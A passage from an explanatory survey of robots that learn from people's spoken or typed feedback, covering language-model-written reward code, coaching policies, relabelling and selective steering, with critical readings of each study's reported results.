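3. Remove a feature that doesn't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

FLEX uses language models to write only the code that measures each feature, though they can write a whole reward function as code. It learns the weights from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) divides the work in the same way. A language model marks the parts of a situation that an instruction makes relevant, and training makes the reward model less sensitive to everything else.

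In a grid-world test that needed all three edits, FLEX got 99% of the way from the worst possible reward to the best. The same language model got 78% when asked to rewrite the list in one step, and a method that could only add features got 69%. Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm and rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than two alternatives. Here too, the researchers had told the participants which preference to teach.

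FLEX ignores amounts, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" has no more effect than "Stay away from the laptop". It also relies on the language model's common sense to generalise. Most people who worry about a laptop will also worry about a phone, but if a coach has an unusual preference, the robot may still generalise it in the usual way.

A robot can also do without the demonstrations. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in advance to act on any combination of four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from obstacles and distance from people. Language models turn a request such as "Please keep clear of my path" into these weights, taking into account the room and who is in it. Like the maze agents, the robot receives a short vector, but this one ranks goals,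 so it stays useful as the robot moves around.

When asked to keep away from people in a home kitchen, the robot increased its average distance from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. It also slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, although the request was about distance. Twenty-four people gave good ratings to the rules that the language models wrote from their preferences, but the robot did not act on those rules in the study. The best language model's numbers differed by 0.10 on average from those the researchers considered correct, and the worst model's by 0.44.

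Some preferences don't fit into weights. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake is vanilla and for 12 people, and later adds "no dairy". The paper's system, GOOD, keeps several candidate lists of goals in plain words. After each exchange, a language model revises the lists and compares them in pairs to find which fits the conversation better. The shopper can read the lists, and a new goal can appear halfway through the conversation. But the agent no longer has a simple sum to maximise, and a language model has to choose how to act on the goals.

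### How much work it is to talk

Before language models, a common way to learn someone's preferences was to show them two robot movements at a time and ask which was better. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) compared this with letting people say how a movement should change. Learning from the comments was 11.3% more time-efficient, and people rated it 23.9% higher.

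The difference can be much larger for people who find repeated choices tiring. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and give their preferences in three ways. There were 153 pairs of options to compare, and people had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Commenting in their own words took a little over six minutes. A questionnaire took just over four, but people rated it more demanding, mentally and physically.

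The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. Shankar and colleagues used a language model to interpret each comment with a framework from occupational therapy, then write decision trees rather than rewards. The trees set the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it gave notifications. Unlike a list of weights, a decision tree can directly include a condition, such as keeping a greater distance only when the robot approaches from the user's left.

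## Language models that turn feedback into robot code and reward code

Language models can write programs much longer than a decision tree. They learned ordinary programming languages from their training text, so they don't need the paired sentences that the soccer parser of 2004 needed. The model receives a description of the robot, the nearby objects and the functions its program may call, then writes the program from a user's typed request. If the robot does badly, the user comments and the model rewrites the program in response.

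The program can control the robot directly. It can also be a reward function, but then a learning algorithm or a planner still has to find movements that earn the reward.

### A reward function in Python

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. For a robot arm with two cubes, the prompt lists each cube's position and speed, the gripper's position and how far it is open, and a function that checks whether the gripper has grasped something. GPT-4 returns Python code that computes a reward at every time step. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4. This feedback reduces the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. Training took between half an hour and ten hours per task.

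The regression in the shape-collecting game could only adjust weights on a fixed list of features. Reward code can also divide a task into stages, for example by rewarding a robot for lifting a cube only after the robot has grasped it. To test whether stages matter, Xie and colleagues removed every "if" statement from reward functions written by experts, leaving a plain sum of terms. Robots still learned three simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, but failed at three harder ones.

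GPT-4's reward functions worked about as well as the experts' or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, which included opening drawers and turning on a tap. For some of these tasks, the prompt contained an expert's reward function for a different task as an example. For six movement tasks that had no expert version, such as a back flip for a one-legged robot, the researchers watched videos of 100 attempts at each and judged that between 94% and 100% succeeded. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real robot arm.

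### Stacking a cube, with two comments

One task was to put cube A on top of cube B and let go of it. In GPT-4's first attempt, the reward at each time step was the sum of three parts:

- up to 1 for having the gripper close to cube A
- 1 for grasping cube A
- up to 1 for holding cube A close to its place on top of cube B

Once cube A was resting on cube B and the robot had let go, a reward of 5 replaced all three.

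The trained robot stacked the cube but never released it, apparently because letting go risked a lower reward. Holding the cube in place earns about 3 per step. Letting go earns 5 if the cube is completely still, but only about 1 if it is moving, because the robot then loses the rewards for grasping and placing.

The comment on this attempt was "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." GPT-4 changed the code to give a reward of 5 if the cube was at rest in the right place, 5 more if the robot had let go, and a penalty of 3 if it was still gripping the cube. After another round of training, the robot succeeded some of the time. The next comment was "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably", and GPT-4 added terms for keeping hold of the cube until it was in position and for how far the gripper was open.

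When the original prompt included an expert's example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without the example, GPT-4 started from a worse reward function and the comments helped less. Each group had only three reward functions.

Xie and colleagues present this as a way for people with no knowledge of programming or reinforcement learning to improve a robot, but they wrote the comments themselves. They looked at the video and a graph of the robot's learning, but not at the code. Anyone watching the video could have said that the robot should let go of the cube, but asking for a "denser reward" requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning.

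### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

Xie and colleagues also checked reward functions that GPT-4 wrote before receiving any error messages, 100 with an example in the prompt and 100 without. Of those written with an example, 90% ran without errors, compared with 87% of the others. Typical errors included using a property that wasn't in the robot's description.

These figures don't count programs that run without errors but reward the wrong behaviour, like the first version of the cube program. Another program, for opening a cabinet door, gives the robot 1 point at every step when the door isn't moving, even if the door is closed and the robot hasn't touched it. Even so, the paper shows a robot opening the door after training on a reward that GPT-4 wrote without being shown an example, perhaps because a stationary door earns slightly more when it is open. In another case, GPT-4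 left out the reward for moving the door, and the robot learned less well. It can be hard to tell from the code alone which mistakes will matter, so someone usually has to train the robot and watch it.

Errors like these persist in newer work. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* also tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, without FLEX's separate editing steps. The resulting reward got the robot 99% of the way from the worst behaviour to the best when the list needed one addition and one removal, but only 64% when it needed a single addition.

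The user's request can also be incomplete, and people often notice a missing detail only when they see the result. When a user told a four-legged robot to lie down, it learned to lie the wrong way up. The user then explained which way its body should face, and GPT-4 wrote a new reward. In earlier tests, the researchers had counted 98 of 100 attempts at lying down as successes, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee that the robot is doing what a particular user had in mind.

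### Teaching robots by chat

With Text2Reward, a user might have to wait hours to see the effect of a comment. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) made the exchange much faster by replacing training with planning. The user types to a simulated robot, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, replies with reward code. A planner then simulates possible movements, picks those that earn the most reward, and keeps planning as the robot moves. A typical exchange took 56 seconds, and users spent most of that time watching the robot.

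The code can apply several rewards in sequence. To pass an apple from one gripper to another, it first rewards the robot for bringing the left gripper to the apple and lifting it. Once the apple is high enough, the code rewards the robot for bringing it to the right gripper, then sets to zero the weight of the reward for holding it with the left. The planner uses these rewards to choose movements, but no policy learns from them, so this part of the system involves no reinforcement learning.

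The teachers were 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers. Of the 29 who described their background, 15 said they had no familiarity with machine-learning models. They taught 78 tasks on five robots:

- a robot dog
- a mobile robot with one arm
- a pair of arms with grippers
- a pair of arms without grippers
- an arm with a three-fingered hand

A teacher had up to seven rounds of feedback for each task and decided whether the robot had succeeded.

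### Predicting the rest of a lesson

During a chat, PaLM 2 can use everything the teacher has said because the conversation is part of its input, but the next chat starts without that conversation. Liang and colleagues therefore saved the conversations and used 299 successful ones to train the model further.

A saved chat starts with a request, then alternates between code and the teacher's comments until the teacher marks the task as a success. Because language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, a model trained on these chats learns to predict both the code and the teacher's reaction to it. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the code is an action, and the model learns what is likely to happen after each action. Liang and colleagues treat teaching as a *partially observable* Markov decision process because what the teacher wants is hidden and the comments give only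 clues to it.

A program that can predict the results of its actions can plan ahead. After each message from the teacher, the system does the following:

1. It generates eight possible continuations of the chat, including the teacher's future comments.
2. It keeps those that reach the end of the lesson within a length limit.
3. It chooses the one with the fewest turns.
4. It sends the robot only the first piece of code from that continuation.

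Suppose the teacher asks the robot dog for a high-five. In one continuation, the dog lifts its paw too low and the teacher corrects it twice. In another, different code works on the first try. The system uses the code from the shorter lesson, waits for the teacher's real reply and then searches again. The name *language model predictive control* comes from model predictive control, an established method that plans robot movements with the same kind of repeated search.

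The model was trained only on successful lessons, so the system assumes that any predicted lesson that ends has succeeded. The search therefore favours short lessons without checking separately how likely they are to work. Liang and colleagues also tried training on failed lessons so that the model could predict failure, but the success rate on new tasks fell by 14 percentage points. The training is supervised learning on text, and the search happens when the model is used, so neither is reinforcement learning.

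### Fewer turns and more successes

Liang and colleagues kept 27 of the 78 tasks out of the training data and had people teach those tasks without knowing which model they were using. One alternative gave the original model similar examples from past chats. Another trained the model to skip the conversation and predict the final, successful code.

| Model | Success on new tasks | Success from the request alone | Success after further messages | Turns per successful chat |
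|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| Original, with examples from past chats | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
| Trained to predict the final code | 59.4% | **41.7%** | 17.8% | **1.6** |
| Trained to predict the whole chat | **66.3%** | 34.8% | **31.5%** | 1.9 |

The success rate rose from 39.4% to 66.3%. The paper's headline gain of 26.9% is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is 68%. The paper also reports that the average number of human corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9, but these figures include the teacher's original request, so actual corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9. These averages cover only successful chats, so they leave out the lessons where teachers struggled most.

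The model trained to predict the final code was best at getting a task right on the first try, but it made less use of later comments. Liang and colleagues suggest using it for the initial request and the model trained on whole chats for corrections. Teachers rated only 26.5% of the whole-chat model's later replies as good, up from 18.1% for the original model. In 11.3% of its chats, the code did not address the teacher's feedback.

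Teachers' practice probably doesn't explain the gains, because their success with the original model hardly changed over the study. But some teachers were much better than others. The researchers labelled the chats of the best quarter "top-user" during training, then had the model act as if every later teacher belonged to this group. In tests with two of the robots, success on new tasks was 10.5 points lower without the label. Training only on the best teachers' chats worked even worse, probably because there were too few chats. The best teachers tended to be kinder and to use fewer numbers. One compared teaching the model to talking to a toddler who knows university physics terms such as "yaw" and "pitch".

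Training on chats about three of the robots also improved the model's success with the other two, which were unfamiliar to it, by 31.5 points over the original model. A second round of training on new chats brought no further improvement.

On eight tasks with real robots, the trained model succeeded 75% of the time and the original 53.8%. The real robot dog needed a separate policy that had learned to imitate the planner, because planning was too slow to keep the robot balanced. Some lessons also transferred badly from simulation. The mobile robot succeeded every time at knocking over a can in simulation, but only 20% of the time in reality, because its arm moved too slowly.

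### Robot programs without a reward, 2026

Several recent systems don't use a reward. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, use Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that control a robot arm directly. The programs call ready-made tools that find objects, choose a grasp and plan a path. Their system, ARCHITECT, records what happens as the program runs, which helps the model connect a user's comment to the faulty code. Because the system doesn't use reinforcement learning, the user can see the effect of a correction on the next attempt.

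In one case, the arm had to put a box of pasta on a shelf. The correction included the words "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". From this, the model wrote a general procedure for putting any object on a surface:

1. Move the object to a point just above the surface.
2. Lower it by up to 25 centimetres, stopping when the arm feels a force of about 5 newtons.
3. Open the gripper and move away.

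The correction didn't mention force or any numbers. It described what should happen, and the model worked out which sensor could detect it.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks with a real robot arm, including closing a drawer and folding a cloth. An expert gave up to five corrections per task, and the researchers then ran each final program ten times. These programs succeeded in 81% of attempts on average. Programs written without corrections, using an older method called Code as Policies, succeeded in 18%, and π0.5, a leading VLA, succeeded in 36%.

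The comparison favours ARCHITECT, since the expert had corrected it on the same tasks and π0.5 had no such help. π0.5 still did better on two of the simplest tasks, moving a banana to a plate and a block to a basket. Comparing ARCHITECT with a version corrected by a vision-language model (VLM) instead of a person is more revealing. That version succeeded in only 38% of attempts. Human and VLM corrections worked equally well on the same two simple tasks, but human corrections worked better on the other six. A person can easily see that the gripper let go too far above a surface, while the VLM may miss this in a camera image. People also know that a baseball is slippery and that the gripper should close on it slowly.

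In a separate study, six people used everyday language, such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left", to teach the arm to stand a cup on a table and then a pasta box on a shelf. Reusing what the system had learned from the cup reduced the average number of requests for help with the box from 4.67 to 0.83. When no corrections were allowed on the box, the arm succeeded for four of the six people if it reused those lessons, and for none if it started afresh. Both failures with reuse were among the three people who had made only one correction on the cup task. If the arm happens to grasp the cup well, nobody comments on the grasp, so the system has no advice to use when it later grasps something badly.

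In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) combined feedback from more people. Twenty participants, seven with no robotics experience, gave 224 comments on 20 simulated tasks. A language model merged similar comments and removed those that conflicted with code that had worked. The robot then succeeded at five new tasks 78% of the time, compared with 42% with unmerged comments and about 30% with none. A real arm succeeded in 88% of attempts, but people could make up to five more comments during each attempt and made 1.5 on average.

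Writing programs directly is faster than training on a reward, but it limits the robot to what its tools can do. ARCHITECT failed most often because of poor grasps, and a comment can help only if the program can choose a better grasp. Reinforcement learning can discover movements that nobody has written a tool for, as when the one-legged robot learned to do a back flip.

Vague requests are also still difficult. In a test where the goal was to put an apple in a pan, ARCHITECT succeeded when told to "Put the apple away", but met 60% of the conditions for success when told only to "Move the apple". The second request doesn't mention a destination, so even a better language model would have to guess it.

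### When the coach can't see what went wrong

A person who sees a robot drop a box may not know whether it misjudged the distance, grasped the box badly or ran a faulty line of code. With ARCHITECT, the person only has to describe what they saw, and the model can look for the cause in the record of the run. But in the six-person study, the system asked for a correction only after an automatic check had found a failure, so people could not comment on problems the check missed.

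Experiments can also make faults easier to see than in ordinary use. The people who corrected FLEX saw the robot's planned movement beside the movement it should have made. At home, users would have to imagine the correct movement. Some mistakes would also not be visible in a single attempt; for example, a robot that keeps a cup away from a laptop by luck looks the same as one that has learned to avoid laptops.

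In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells a person in plain language which feature it is unsure about, then asks for a demonstration of the task. The researchers designed a study to compare this with letting people watch the robot's current behaviour and work out the problem themselves. They expected the explanation to lead to more useful demonstrations, since someone told that the robot is unsure about laptops can choose a demonstration with a laptop in the way.

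## Robots that keep what a coach has told them

ARCHITECT can keep a correction by saving new lines of code, but most current robots run on neural networks, which have no such lines to edit. Developers normally retrain a network on recorded movements, but a sentence such as "move a bit to the left" contains no movements to copy. Some researchers therefore leave the network unchanged. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), for example, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues turn a sentence into a small adjustment to the actions the network outputs.

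Two other projects used a coach's words to change the policy itself, so that the robot would do better after the coaching ended. People talked to a real robot in the first project, and a vision-language model (VLM) coached a simulated robot in the second.

### One policy gives commands and another follows them

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits control of a two-armed robot between two policies. Every four seconds, the high-level policy takes camera images from the last few seconds and issues a short English command, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy takes that command, the current images and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces the movements.

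A coach who sees a mistake says "stop" (or, more politely, "pardon") and then gives a correction. The low-level policy receives the coach's words in place of the high-level policy's command:

a ~ π_L(a | o, ℓ_user) if the coach has stepped in

a ~ π_L(a | o, ℓ_H) otherwise

Here π_L is the low-level policy, o is what the robot observes, ℓ_user is the correction and ℓ_H is the command from the high-level policy, π_H.

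Besides using the correction in the current attempt, the system saves it with the camera images, going back two seconds before the coach spoke to allow for reaction time. This recording is a complete training example for the high-level policy, with the images as the input and the coach's sentence as the correct output. Suppose the gripper closes just to the right of a sponge and the coach says "move to the left". After retraining, the high-level policy is more likely to issue "move to the left" when the images look similar. The recording is no use for retraining the low-level policy because it doesn't demonstrate the right movements.

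Each round of retraining combines all the corrections so far with the original training data, D:

π_H(n+1) = retrain π_H(n) on D ∪ D_corr(1) ∪ … ∪ D_corr(n)

The low-level policy stays fixed, and the coach takes over only the commands. The idea comes from an older method in which a person takes over the controls when a robot makes a mistake, and the robot learns to copy the person's movements.

### Teaching the robot to follow corrections

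All this depends on a low-level policy that can already follow instructions such as "move to the left" or "shake the bag". To train it, operators steered the robot through each task by remote control and said each step aloud before doing it. Speech-recognition software transcribed their speech, and the operators pressed one of two foot pedals to mark each step as a normal instruction or a correction. The researchers removed the movements just before each correction, because a robot trained to copy them would learn to make the same mistakes.

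People and robots make different mistakes, so the operators also watched early versions of the robot. Whenever they wished they could tell it to do something, such as adjust its gripper slightly, they recorded a demonstration of that too. Talking to the robot is easy for the coach only because of all this earlier work, which for one task produced 1,170 demonstrations with over 41,000 labelled steps and 1,054 different commands.

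The high-level policy picks the command from its training data that best matches its output, so it can repeat a coach's words but can't combine them in new ways.

### Packing bags, mixing snacks and cleaning plates

Shi and colleagues tested the robot on three tasks, each with several stages. It had to put a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, where the tape holder had only about 2 millimetres to spare. It also had to make trail mix by scooping nuts and other ingredients into a bag, and scrub sticky gummy bears off a plate.

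Each version of the system had 20 trials. The gains in the table are in percentage points and range from the least improved stage to the most improved.

| Task | Success before coaching | Gain with a live coach | Gain after retraining, without a coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for three | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for three | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
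| Plate cleaning | 85% for picking up the plate and sponge, 60% of gummy bears removed | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The paper's introduction describes these results as improvements "from 15% to 50%" with a live coach and "from 15% to 45%" after retraining. These figures are the smallest and largest gains across the three tasks, although the wording suggests success rates before and after. In bag packing, the robot had never got all three items into the bag. A gain of at least 20 points means it did so at least 4 times out of 20 after retraining. That is a real improvement, but the robot still failed most of the time at this stage.

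After two or three rounds, the coaches had given 2,028 corrections for bag packing, 292 for trail mix and 348 for plate cleaning, equal to only 4% to 11% of the number of labelled steps in the demonstrations. Before retraining, the high-level policy hardly ever issued a correction, although its training data contained many. Afterwards, it would issue commands to the low-level policy such as "open the gripper wider" before another attempt to grasp something, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag.

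The robot therefore kept much of the benefit of live coaching after the coach left, though it kept the least in the trail mix task. But even with a person choosing the corrections, the robot often failed. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come mainly from the low-level policy, because a correct command doesn't help a robot that can't carry it out.

The coaches count as non-experts because none of them had a background in computer science or robotics research. But the same group of operators had recorded the demonstrations, so they probably had a good idea of which phrases the robot could follow. Someone using the robot for the first time might say things that had no equivalent in its training data.

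Retraining can also turn a coach's one-time request into lasting behavior. The paper gives "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" as an example of a spoken preference. The high-level policy takes in images but no request from the user, so if it were trained on that remark, it might add extra M&M's to everyone's bag.

### Requests in the user's own words

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) addressed this limitation by giving the high-level policy the user's request as well as the images. The high-level policy is now a VLM, and the low-level policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA). If someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the VLM sends the VLA one short command at a time, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It updates the command every second and whenever the user speaks. Because the VLM receives the images, it can link "that's not trash" to the bowl in the robot's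 gripper, and the robot puts the bowl back on the table.

Training this policy required many examples of requests and interruptions, which the researchers generated from existing demonstrations. They cut each demonstration into steps of one to three seconds and labelled each step. Another VLM then used the images and the label to generate something a user might have said beforehand. For a step in which the robot picks up a KitKat, the VLM might generate "Can you get me something sweet?" This is a form of hindsight relabelling, since the request is written after the movement has been recorded.

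The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each system. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o controlling the same VLA. In one error, GPT-4o told the VLA to "pick up bermuda triangle". A version of Hi Robot trained without the invented requests ignored the correction "this is not trash" and put forbidden ingredients, such as pickles, into sandwiches.

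When an expert typed the commands instead, the VLA carried them out almost perfectly. In the bag-packing result, by contrast, the robot often failed even with a person in charge. The main weakness was now in choosing commands rather than carrying them out.

Hi Robot is better than its predecessor at understanding an unexpected remark but makes less use of it afterwards. The paper describes no retraining on what users say during a task, so a user who stops the robot from throwing away a bowl may have to make the same correction the next day.

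### Talking a robot through an air fryer

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines a flexible VLA with training on a coach's words. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced an earlier VLA in the series, had already used human supervisors' spoken commands as training data for choosing the next step. Ai, Amin and colleagues used such commands to teach tasks for which they had not deliberately collected robot demonstrations.

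One task was to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Physical Intelligence, which developed the robot's software, reports that the robot made a few false starts and then managed part of the task when it received only one instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a high-level policy on the recorded instructions. This policy takes the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far, and produces the next instruction.

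On five tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with a live coach. It learned these tasks without anyone steering it by remote control. Earlier VLAs in the series performed very poorly under the same coaching because they were worse at following instructions, so here too the method depends on what the robot can already do. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is too large and varied to say definitively which tasks the robot had never seen. Some of the data did include similar appliances.

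### A machine coach for a stalled robot

In all these systems, a high-level policy still has to issue commands after the human stops coaching. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that policy too. Its coach is a VLM, and the robot eventually works from the original instruction alone.

The research began with robots in simulated kitchens that often finished one step of a task and then stalled. Two robot policies had success rates of 79.2% and 86.2% on individual steps, such as opening a cabinet. In one task with several steps, however, the robot picked up a mug it was supposed to heat, then did nothing useful for the rest of the attempt. After 320 time steps without progress, a robot had only about a 3% chance of making any in the next 320.

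The coach is Qwen3.8-27B, a VLM that the researchers used without further training. Before each chunk of movements, it receives the task instruction g, the camera images x and a prepared list of the task's steps, V(g). It selects the first step that the robot has not finished, or returns KEEP if all of them are done:

z = coach(g, V(g), x)

ℓ = g if z is KEEP, otherwise step z from the list V(g)

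The policy then receives ℓ as its instruction. For a task that involves warming a croissant, the list has two entries, one for moving the croissant from its plate to the pan and one for lighting a particular burner. The coach should choose the first until the croissant is in the pan, then the second until the burner is on.

The VLM's job is much easier than that of the human coaches, whose corrections included "use the sponge to open the bag wider". It only has to judge how far the robot has got, without thinking of a step or finding words that the robot will understand. In the bag-packing experiments of 2024, GPT-4V had to choose from 50 commands, many of them small movements, and told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. VLMs have improved since then, but the shorter list probably helped too.

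### What the right words did

To measure the effect of the coach's words, Tao and colleagues saved 500 simulated situations in which a robot had stalled. They restarted the robot from each one several times, changing only the instruction. An "ideal coach", a program with direct access to the simulator, always named the correct next step.

With the ideal coach, stalled robots completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often, an increase of 10.5 percentage points from about 3% to about 13%. A single instruction clearly helped, but most robots still didn't complete the subgoal within the 320-step limit, so the paper's conclusion that the instruction "resolves" the stall is too strong. In the 261 situations that the researchers used to compare coaches, the VLM achieved 91% of the ideal coach's gain using only camera images.

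The researchers used 228 of the situations to test whether any change of wording would get the stalled robot moving again. Paraphrasing the original instruction raised subgoal completion by only 1.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance, while naming the correct next step did 9.4 points better than the paraphrase. Naming a wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the task than keeping the original instruction, so the effect depended on the content of the advice.

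### Training on success, without the coach's words

The next stage is to make the improvement last. The researchers let the coach guide the robot through 18 tasks and kept only the successful attempts. They then replaced every instruction from the coach with the original one:

D_coach = {(τ, g) : attempt τ succeeded at task g}

In the new data, the robot finishes the whole task as if it had received only the instruction g. The steps are similar to those of advice distillation, in which a policy learned to copy coached attempts without seeing the advice.

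The policy that Tao and colleagues retrained is a "world action model", which predicts the next few frames of video as well as the robot's movements. They updated only part of the network that makes the video predictions:

min over θ_video of (1 − α) E_human [L_video] + α E_coach [L_video]

L_video measures the error in the predicted frames. The first term uses human demonstrations and the second uses the coached successes. With α = 0.2, a fifth of the training examples came from coaching.

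The robot could be taught by changing only its predictions, because it had produced all the movements in the coached attempts itself. It still had to learn which event comes next when it is told to heat a mug and is already holding the mug. Once the video part of the network predicts that event, the movement part can act on the prediction without being changed.

To see whether the coaching mattered, the researchers also retrained copies of the policy on other data, with the same number of examples for each task. They tested every version 1,080 times in kitchens that had not appeared in training:

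| Version of the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
| Original policy with the VLM coach still present | 41.9% |
| Retrained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Retrained on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| Retrained on coached successes that kept the coach's instructions | 51.7% |
| Retrained on relabelled successes, with a coach that saw only images | 56.8% |
| Retrained on relabelled successes, with a coach that read the simulator's state | **59.3%** |

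The main figure of 59.3% comes from a coach that was given a written description of where every object was, which would not be available in a real kitchen. The figure with images alone, 56.8%, is a better guide to what the method could do outside a simulator. That is 4.8 points higher than training on the robot's own successes, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 9.5 points. Training on more human demonstrations may have added so little because the original policy had already learned from the same collection.

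Relabelling was essential because without it, the robot learned how to respond to an instruction to turn on the burner, which nobody gave at test time. The bag-packing system, by contrast, had to keep the coach's words in the data because its high-level policy was learning to produce them.

The improvement was uneven. Success at filling a kettle rose from 18.3% to 70.0% and at heating a mug from 41.7% to 86.7%, while 4 of the 18 tasks did not improve. Gains tended to be largest on tasks where the coach had helped the robot succeed from starting positions in which it otherwise failed, since the robot can't collect those successes by practising alone.

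All of this took place in simulation, where a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. In a real kitchen, a person or another model would have to judge that, and any failure they mistook for a success would become an example for the robot to copy. The robot was also trained and tested on the same 18 tasks, so the results don't show whether it got worse at anything else.

### Why the coach did harm when it stayed

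The coach provided useful training data, but keeping it on during the tests lowered the robot's success rate from 47.4% to 41.9%. The robot did complete 28.7% of the attempts it had failed on its own when it had the coach's help.

In 1,000 attempts, the robot working alone would succeed in 474 and fail in 526. The coach turns about 151 of those failures into successes. But the robot succeeds in only 419 attempts with the coach, so about 268 of the original successes remain. The other 206 or so become failures, so the coach spoils more attempts than it saves overall. Some changes in both directions are luck, since a robot can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

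A person coaching a robot usually keeps quiet while things are going well, but the selection rule makes this VLM choose an instruction before every chunk of movements, about 43 times per attempt. Tao and colleagues attribute the loss to the VLM redirecting attempts the robot would have completed. If the VLM misjudges which step the robot has reached, it names the wrong step, and the earlier test showed that wrong steps do harm.

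The coach's mistakes do less harm during the collection of training data, because the researchers discard the attempts it ruins. From the same starting positions, the robot succeeded 694 times with the coach and 794 times without it. The 694 successes were still better for training, because about a third of them came from positions where the robot failed without the coach.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* reports that systems in which a model stays in charge can outperform a VLA working alone if their designers choose the components well. The VLM in CoachSI had no training on robot data, and the rule didn't let it leave a robot alone mid-task.

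### Learning when to say nothing

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a language model to decide whether to coach. They call the result "mostly harmless" steering. Like the coach in CoachSI, their model changes the instructions a robot receives, but the robot's policy stays fixed, so the robot still needs the model.

The researchers first have to find instructions that work, because a VLA can behave very differently when given two sentences with the same meaning. They start with videos of the robot and have a VLM describe each step. The language model GPT-5.4 then rewrites each sequence of descriptions in 16 ways. The researchers test these versions on the robot, keep the one that raises its success rate most, and train the coaching model to produce similar instructions from camera images.

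The second problem is to predict when these instructions will help. A small network, ψ, takes the first camera images and the task, then estimates how much coaching would raise or lower the success rate. The obvious rule is to coach whenever the estimate is zero or more. But estimates can be wrong, especially in unfamiliar scenes, so the researchers set a stricter threshold, q, using separate cases in which they knew that coaching had done harm. The threshold satisfies:

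P(ψ ≥ q | coaching does harm) ≤ α

Suppose they have 19 harmful cases and want α = 0.1. They rank the cases by ψ and set q to the 18th-lowest score. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 2 in 20 chance of scoring above q. If ψ falls below q, the robot receives the original instruction.

With the zero threshold, the system coached in 38.9% of the simulated cases where coaching did harm. The stricter threshold cut this to 9.3%, close to the 10% target, and on a real robot arm it cut the share from 61.1% to 2.2%. In simulation, the system still coached in 67.8% of the cases where coaching helped, down slightly from 70.2%.

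Most of the benefit came from coaching selectively. Across the simulated tests, the robot succeeded about 70.0% of the time without coaching and 70.9% when the model always coached. The success rate rose to 75.0% when the model coached only if ψ was at least zero, and to 76.0% with the stricter threshold.

In one real task, the arm had to put a bowl on top of a microwave and close the door, but the instruction called the microwave an "oven". Over 30 trials, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time with that instruction alone. Coaching with the zero threshold reduced this to 46.7%. With the stricter threshold, the system mostly did not intervene, and the success rate was 70.0%.

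Nobody has shown that this method would have prevented the loss in CoachSI, which used different robots and tasks. The guarantee also applies only when new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The system decides only once, at the start of an attempt, whether to coach, so it could not start coaching a robot that begins well and then stalls with a mug in its gripper.

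## What a one-sentence correction can and cannot fix in a trained robot, 2026

The coaches in CoachSI and "mostly harmless" steering changed the instruction a robot received, so the robot still had to interpret the new words. CorrectVLA, which Kwon and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, bypasses the robot's language input. A person watches one failed attempt and writes one sentence about it. The system converts the sentence into a few numbers and adds them to the movements a VLA produces, without changing the VLA itself. It reuses the numbers when the robot tries the same task again.

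### From a sentence to a push

At each time step, the VLA outputs seven numbers. Three move the gripper (forward or back, left or right, up or down), three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, translates each clause of the coach's sentence into four items. For "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", they are:

- **dimension:** z, the vertical
- **direction:** −1, or down
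- **size:** more
- **time window:** 1.0 to 2.0 seconds

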